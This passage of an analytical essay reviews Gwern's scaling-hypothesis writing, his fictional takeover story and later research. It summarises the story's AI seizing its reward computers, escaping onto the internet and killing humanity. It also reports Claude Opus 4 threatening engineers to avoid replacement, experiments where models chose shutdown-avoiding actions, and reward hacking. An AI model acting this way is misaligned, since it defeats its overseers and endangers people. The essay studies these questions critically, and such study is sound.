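Gwern compared the 1.73 with a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and wrote that GPT-3 had halved it. The comparison is mistaken because the two numbers are in different units. He had calculated GPT-2's loss from its perplexity of about 10, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, so that loss is in bits. Kaplan and colleagues measure loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Their formula gives 1.76 nats at GPT-3's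 compute, so Gwern's 1.73 must also be in nats.

| Model | Perplexity | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3 | 5.7 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 3.5 | 1.24 | 1.80 |

The loss therefore fell by about a quarter, though this figure is approximate because GPT-3 used a broader mix of text. The correction helps Gwern's argument. He had asked what a further 30% improvement might bring if a 50% improvement had brought so much, but the next thousandfold increase would cut the loss by about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had.

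In a footnote he also estimated when a model might match people. He guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a human, which put human loss at 0.86, and calculated that reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That might be possible in 2027 if the compute used for the largest models kept doubling every 3.4 months. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the compute trend to break.

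The guess depends on comparisons of perplexity. Halving GPT-3's perplexity would lower its loss to 1.04 nats rather than halve it, and the formula reaches that loss at about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute. Reading "twice the error" as perplexity rather than loss therefore changes the compute estimate by a factor of more than 50.

The formula also has no lower limit, although no model can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues already noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as *L* = *L*∞ + *AC*^−α, where *L*∞ is the floor, and treats it as a fit to a limited range of experiments rather than a universal law. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study also changed the recommended division of compute between parameters and data. None of these formulas predicts abilities, and Gwern answered "I don't know" when he asked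 himself what a larger model would learn.

### Forerunners and forecasters

Gwern rejected the scaling hypothesis when he became interested in AI in 2004, and he gives most of the credit for it to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec forecast that affordable computers would reach the level of a lizard or mouse in the 2010s and of a human in the 2020s. He also expected AI researchers to wait for cheap hardware, because the owners of supercomputers would reserve them for more prestigious work. In 2012 a graduate student using two consumer graphics cards trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the boom in deep learning.

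The essay also draws on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which use more compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were willing to bet money on this idea. Sutskever said conviction was what had been missing. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research that turned the idea into measurable curves.

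Gwern attacks experts, most of whom had expected neural networks to stall. He says they had no model of how AI progresses, avoided numerical predictions and rarely admitted their mistakes. He concludes that their reassurances about the dangers of AI are meaningless because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis were true. He compares their tone to that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb.

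Gwern's demand that sceptics say in advance which result would change their minds is reasonable. His diagnosis of them is weaker, because he names few of the experts and spends much of the passage mocking how they sound. He also knew of nobody, including the believers in scaling, who had made a numerical prediction of when GPT-3's abilities would appear.

### Nostalgebraist's objections

*GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020) was a more detailed challenge, written by a blogger who had used GPT-2 extensively and ran a chatbot based on it. Nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and questioned the evidence for meta-learning. On one set of language tests, one example in the prompt helped, but more examples added little. The arithmetic tests gave the model 50 solved problems, though anyone able to add would understand the task after a few. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo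 replied that the result was important because it confirmed a prediction that bigger models would be more capable. Gwern dismissed the post as quibbling over benchmarks.

The complaint that GPT-3 had no new design does little harm to Gwern's argument, which depends on exactly that. The objection about examples is more serious. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist divided the case for scaling into four claims:

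1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the natural unpredictability of text.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of human abilities.
4. Models become smarter quickly enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter soon.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three and disputed the fourth, arguing that if the important abilities lie in the last tiny fraction of the loss, a model might need impossible amounts of compute to acquire them. Gwern disagreed on the grounds that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2, so nostalgebraist examined the evidence for that claim.

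Prompts were a poor test of a model's ability, because a larger model may only be better at inferring the task. Experiments by Janus suggested that GPT-3 could already translate French and that the examples in a prompt only indicated that it should. BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, did roughly as well as GPT-3 on most of the tests after fine-tuning, often on more examples than GPT-3 was given. Either the prompts had hidden much of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added little. Gwern agreed that prompts understate what a model can do, but he took this as a reason to expect more from GPT-3.

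Nostalgebraist also thought that Gwern's ratio of good samples to bad ones hid how the model failed. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test usually knows about half the material, but a language model may get the same fact right, then wrong, then right again. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then reappears alive in a hospital, after which the text turns into a film review. In nostalgebraist's experience, larger models went longer before failing but failed just as badly.

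Janus replied that failing less often can amount to a new ability. If a task takes 100 steps and one serious mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing it (0.9^100). At 99% per step, the chance is about 37% (0.99^100). Nostalgebraist had not considered this argument, and answered that it applies only where a model's accuracy is passing through the right range.

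By the time the draft appeared in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it and had added notes acknowledging early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on some tasks jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. In the draft, nostalgebraist had also predicted that larger models would be useful but no smarter than GPT-3 in any new way, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Later models proved that wrong, but their developers had also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their success does not show how much of the improvement came from scaling up pretraining.

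## The takeover story and the record of the forecasts, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Gwern published a list of forecasts for the following two years and a short story about an AI that takes over the world. In both, Gwern assumed that scaling would continue.

### A takeover in fiction

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is Gwern's story of a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful within hours, days or weeks. He tries to use only methods and scaling effects that researchers already knew. The title refers to Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office. The plot draws on an old thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips.

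A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional company, needs error bars for a paper, so he starts another run of an experiment called HQU and goes out for the evening. HQU breeds learning programs, tests them on a huge variety of games, texts and websites, and gives more computing power to the ones that earn the most reward.

The researcher doesn't have to report the HQU run to anybody because it stays under the limit in a fictional treaty. The treaty requires companies to report runs above 50,000 petaflop/s-days, which is about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 14 times the amount used to train GPT-3. The limit excludes the computing that went into the older models and datasets HQU builds on.

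Later events have supported this part of the plot. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his warning in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on AI. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

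During the night HQU forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and realises that its reward comes from another piece of software. Then it reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy. HQU learns partly by predicting text, so it constantly guesses at the situation behind the words. Its own history looks like a Clippy's, and the idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves its predictions, so HQU gives the idea a probability of 0.001%.

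That matters because HQU also imagines how Clippy's story ends. Clippy seizes the computers that calculate its reward and sets the reward as high as it likes. A probability of 0.001% is one in 100,000, so if failure carries no penalty, behaving like Clippy looks worthwhile once the imagined reward is more than 100,000 times the ordinary one. HQU can always imagine a reward that large, because Clippy would choose the number itself.

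HQU begins to favour the actions Clippy would take, notices this, and treats it as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability it assigns to being Clippy reaches 0.1% and then rises by one unit of log-odds an hour. If log-odds here means the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds multiply by about 2.7 each hour and reach even odds in about seven hours. HQU escapes onto the internet, gathers money and computing power, trains a much more capable successor, and destroys humanity within about a month.

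The story also dramatises Gwern's 2016 argument about tools and agents. MoogleBook trains HQU to act because a tool would be less useful to the company. A government laboratory has a larger and much safer system, in which humans or fixed models can inspect every message between the parts, but these checks make it slow. The system detects the danger. Its overseers decide to rerun the analysis in case of a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the system in the meantime.

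### The readers' objections

The LessWrong post sharing the story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, drew 121 comments. Many readers admired the story's hundreds of links to real research. A commenter, Jiro, called them a "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which a speaker makes more claims than an opponent has time to check.

Another commenter, LGS, gave an example. For its mention of networks that learn to search ahead internally, the story cited the paper on MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. But MuZero's designers wrote the search into the program by hand. Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, replied that MuZero's network learns to predict the results of that search, so it may have learned to do some searching itself. LGS asked whether the paper showed that it had. LGS was right about this citation, because a paper cited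 for a known effect has to show that the effect occurs.

Gwern answered mainly that he wanted readers to go through the story once without the links, dismissing the technology as made up, and then find out on a second reading how much of it existed. He settled on a "reader mode" that hides the links until the reader reaches the end. A cryptography researcher complained that one software flaw in the plot was too impractical for anyone to have built. Gwern said he had chosen it because cryptocurrency projects make mistakes that bad all the time.

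Other readers questioned the plot. Some thought Clippy would struggle in the physical world, because it would need mines, power stations and factories to keep its computers running after the humans were gone. Gwern replied that running some computers takes far less electricity than running a civilisation, and that Clippy would have plenty of time to solve the problem.

The turning point drew the best objections. A commenter called mlogan pointed out that HQU could equally read about a well-behaved AI and suspect that it was one. Someone else doubted that HQU would calculate expected rewards at all, since training reinforces whatever actions earned reward in the past, and that need not produce a planner. A defender answered the first objection by saying that the Clippy text gives HQU a plan that it estimates would earn a high reward, while stories about friendly AI do not. That is a reasonable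 answer, but it makes HQU's identity almost irrelevant, because seizing the reward would earn the same amount whether or not HQU is Clippy. The plot then depends on whether training produces an AI that plans for reward in this way, which the second objection disputes.

Near the end, the narrator assures readers that Clippy only "fake-plans" and "fake-thinks", and adds that the deaths are real. When asked whether he meant this, Gwern said he was mocking people who insist that AI can never "really" do something. He argued that if an AI can do the same things without the missing quality, its absence has no bearing on safety.

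### Experiments on stories about AI

One reader, Yitz, joked that the story suggested a simple remedy, filling the internet with plausible tales of friendly AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues later tested something close to this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's data. They added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the data for two others, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in dangerous situations.

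The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had invented documents covering situations like those in the first set of questions, but wrote none for the second set. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
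|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random answering would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples corrupt a model, and the rise disappears on the second set. The effect of good examples is much larger and carries over to new questions. It also persisted after further training as a chatbot. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the idea that bad examples simply corrupt a model. All of these models were small and only picked answers, so the results are limited evidence of how an AI would act in the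 world.

In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now attributes this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil. The company's explanation is not backed by a controlled comparison like the one Tice and colleagues made.

Attempts to use training text as protection have had mixed results. Several concern reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. A model that learns to cheat can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, perhaps because the training also teaches it that it is the sort of AI that does bad things. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers in which documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character stopped this unrelated misbehavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes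 a similar attempt that did not stop it, using about 56,000 documents and a 70-billion-parameter model. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent it with their good examples.

These studies support one part of Gwern's plot, that a model can get its idea of how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. None of them tests the other part, in which a tiny chance of an enormous imagined reward dominates the model's decisions.

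### The forecasts of May 2022

In the 2020 essay, Gwern doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race. That was roughly right for GPT-3. Other organisations took a year or more to build similar models, and the real rush began only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Six months before that launch, Gwern made forecasts for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He first posted the piece on Reddit, and has since added his own verdicts in brackets and a link to an outside evaluation from October 2024. He gave no probabilities, so scoring the forecasts takes some judgement.

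Gwern expected large firms to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He thought they would use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while startups built the striking applications. He now calls this his "most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT panicked the big companies into releasing their own models. He doesn't feel bad about the mistake, because nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would be. That excuses him for missing the date, but not for assuming that the firms would stay cautious, since his own 2016 essay had argued that competition wears down caution.

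His forecast that parameter counts would stop growing came from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published that spring. Earlier scaling laws had implied that most extra compute should go into a bigger network. The study found that parameters and training data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most tests.

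Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. Google's PaLM, then the largest ordinary ("dense") model, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. If *D* is 20*N*, the best size for that compute is √(2.5 × 10^24 / 120), or about 145 billion parameters. PaLM's actual size would be the best one only with nearly 14 times as much compute.

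Gwern therefore predicted that PaLM would remain the largest dense model. Meta's Llama 3.1 of 2024, one of the largest dense models whose size is public, had 405 billion parameters. The leading laboratories keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders cannot check whether he was right. Total parameter counts kept rising in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token, and some of these have more than a trillion parameters. Gwern had allowed for this, since he thought such designs might finally become useful.

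He also predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, however good robotics became, because the cars could not run the largest models and their makers could not tolerate rare failures. This was wrong, though he has not marked it as such. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, put the figure at more than half a million that November. It also reported Waymo's own estimate, based on more than 270 million driverless miles, that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rare failures still hold the cars back, as Gwern expected. Fortune reported that California had barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure.

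His best forecast was only a suggestion that mathematics might provide the surprise he expected, because automated theorem proving looked close to a sudden jump. In July 2024, just after the two-year period his forecast covered, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

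In Gwern's story, the version of Clippy that has just overrun the internet cannot solve any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has now helped to solve one of the seven without any such takeover, so skill at mathematics was a poor guide to how close the rest of the plot was.

Gwern's notes on several smaller forecasts are less tidy:

| Forecast | Gwern's later verdict |
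|---|---|
| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and were sued |
| Neural networks will take the lead on data in tables | Largely true |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Not yet proven, and researchers moved on |
| Models that train continuously will keep learning without special methods | Well supported by research, not yet used in practice |
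| Simpler networks may replace attention | Still plausible, not used in practice |
| A larger version of Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, may generalise well | Unknown, because Google moved DeepMind's effort to its Gemini models |

He grades the forecasts leniently. A forecast for 2024 that is "still plausible" in 2025 has failed as a two-year forecast, even if it comes true later. Gwern did warn at the end of the piece that most of what people expect will not happen within two years, though most of it will within ten or twenty.

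### Algorithms and compute

Most of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan helped lead the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Training most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, a figure about 320 times GPT-3's training compute.

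In a 2020 footnote, Gwern estimated that matching humans at predicting text would take about 7,000 times more compute than Kaplan's figure. The two numbers measure different things, because much of what Claude can do comes from reinforcement learning, not from predicting text. Kaplan's figure also leaves out some models. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's wording allows its largest models to have used more compute. Even so, the rapid doubling of compute that Gwern's footnote relied on did not last.

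"Algorithms" may also be too narrow a word for what improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they scored the models on fairly easy questions, so the proportions could be quite different for frontier models. But the result fits Gwern's old emphasis on varied data better than an account that credits progress to clever network designs.

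Finding better methods also takes compute, which Kaplan still ranks as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is what researchers have for experiments. With the same staff, ten times the compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

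Gwern had made the same case to Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He said that published papers give a false picture of where ideas come from because they leave out the trial and error. In his account, a researcher with little compute tries a good idea a few times, sees it fail and gives up. He said that a form of the residual network, which transformed image recognition in 2015, had already appeared in 1988 and worked, but at a scale too small to be useful. The view that compute comes first and algorithms follow is easier to defend in 2026 than the 2020 essay's view that progress came from training ever larger versions of a design that already worked.

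In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, the measure at the centre of Gwern's pretraining argument. They would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first doubt about using it as a limit is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

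### Writing for AI readers

Between 2005 and 2010, Gwern expected artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, to arrive well after 2050. After the image-recognition breakthroughs of the early 2010s, his estimated date moved about two years earlier each year. By the time he spoke to Patel, he was using 2028, a date he attributed to Anthropic, as a starting point for his own plans. He said that if the date proved too early, he would have lost little, because he could go back to the projects he had put off.

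He no longer started work that an AI could soon do for him, unless he enjoyed it. For some projects he would only describe what he wanted and why, and leave the rest to a later AI. He also wanted to write down preferences and judgements that existed nowhere else, because an AI could not have them for him.

Gwern told Patel that to write is to vote "on the future of the Shoggoth", a popular nickname for large language models taken from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. He argued that values nobody has written down do not exist for the model, and that anyone who doesn't work at a leading laboratory has few other ways to influence it. His example was the journalist Kevin Roose, who published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Gwern said that later models from several companies treated Roose badly because they had learned about the episode.

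One person's writing has little influence on a model. The smallest amount of invented text that Tice and colleagues used was 500 million tokens. Gwern's site held about 4.4 million words in November 2022, or perhaps 6 million tokens, so matching that amount would take about eighty sites of its size. A writer has a better chance of shaping what a model learns about the writer, since there is less competing text.

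Gwern's influence on people is also hard to measure. Patel introduced him as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI", but did not say whom. When Gwern listed others who had been right about scaling, he named Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but did not claim to have persuaded either. Tice and colleagues, who tested an idea close to the one in the Clippy story, thank Alex Turner, nostalgebraist, Janus and Joe Carlsmith, but not Gwern, for the essays that inspired their work.
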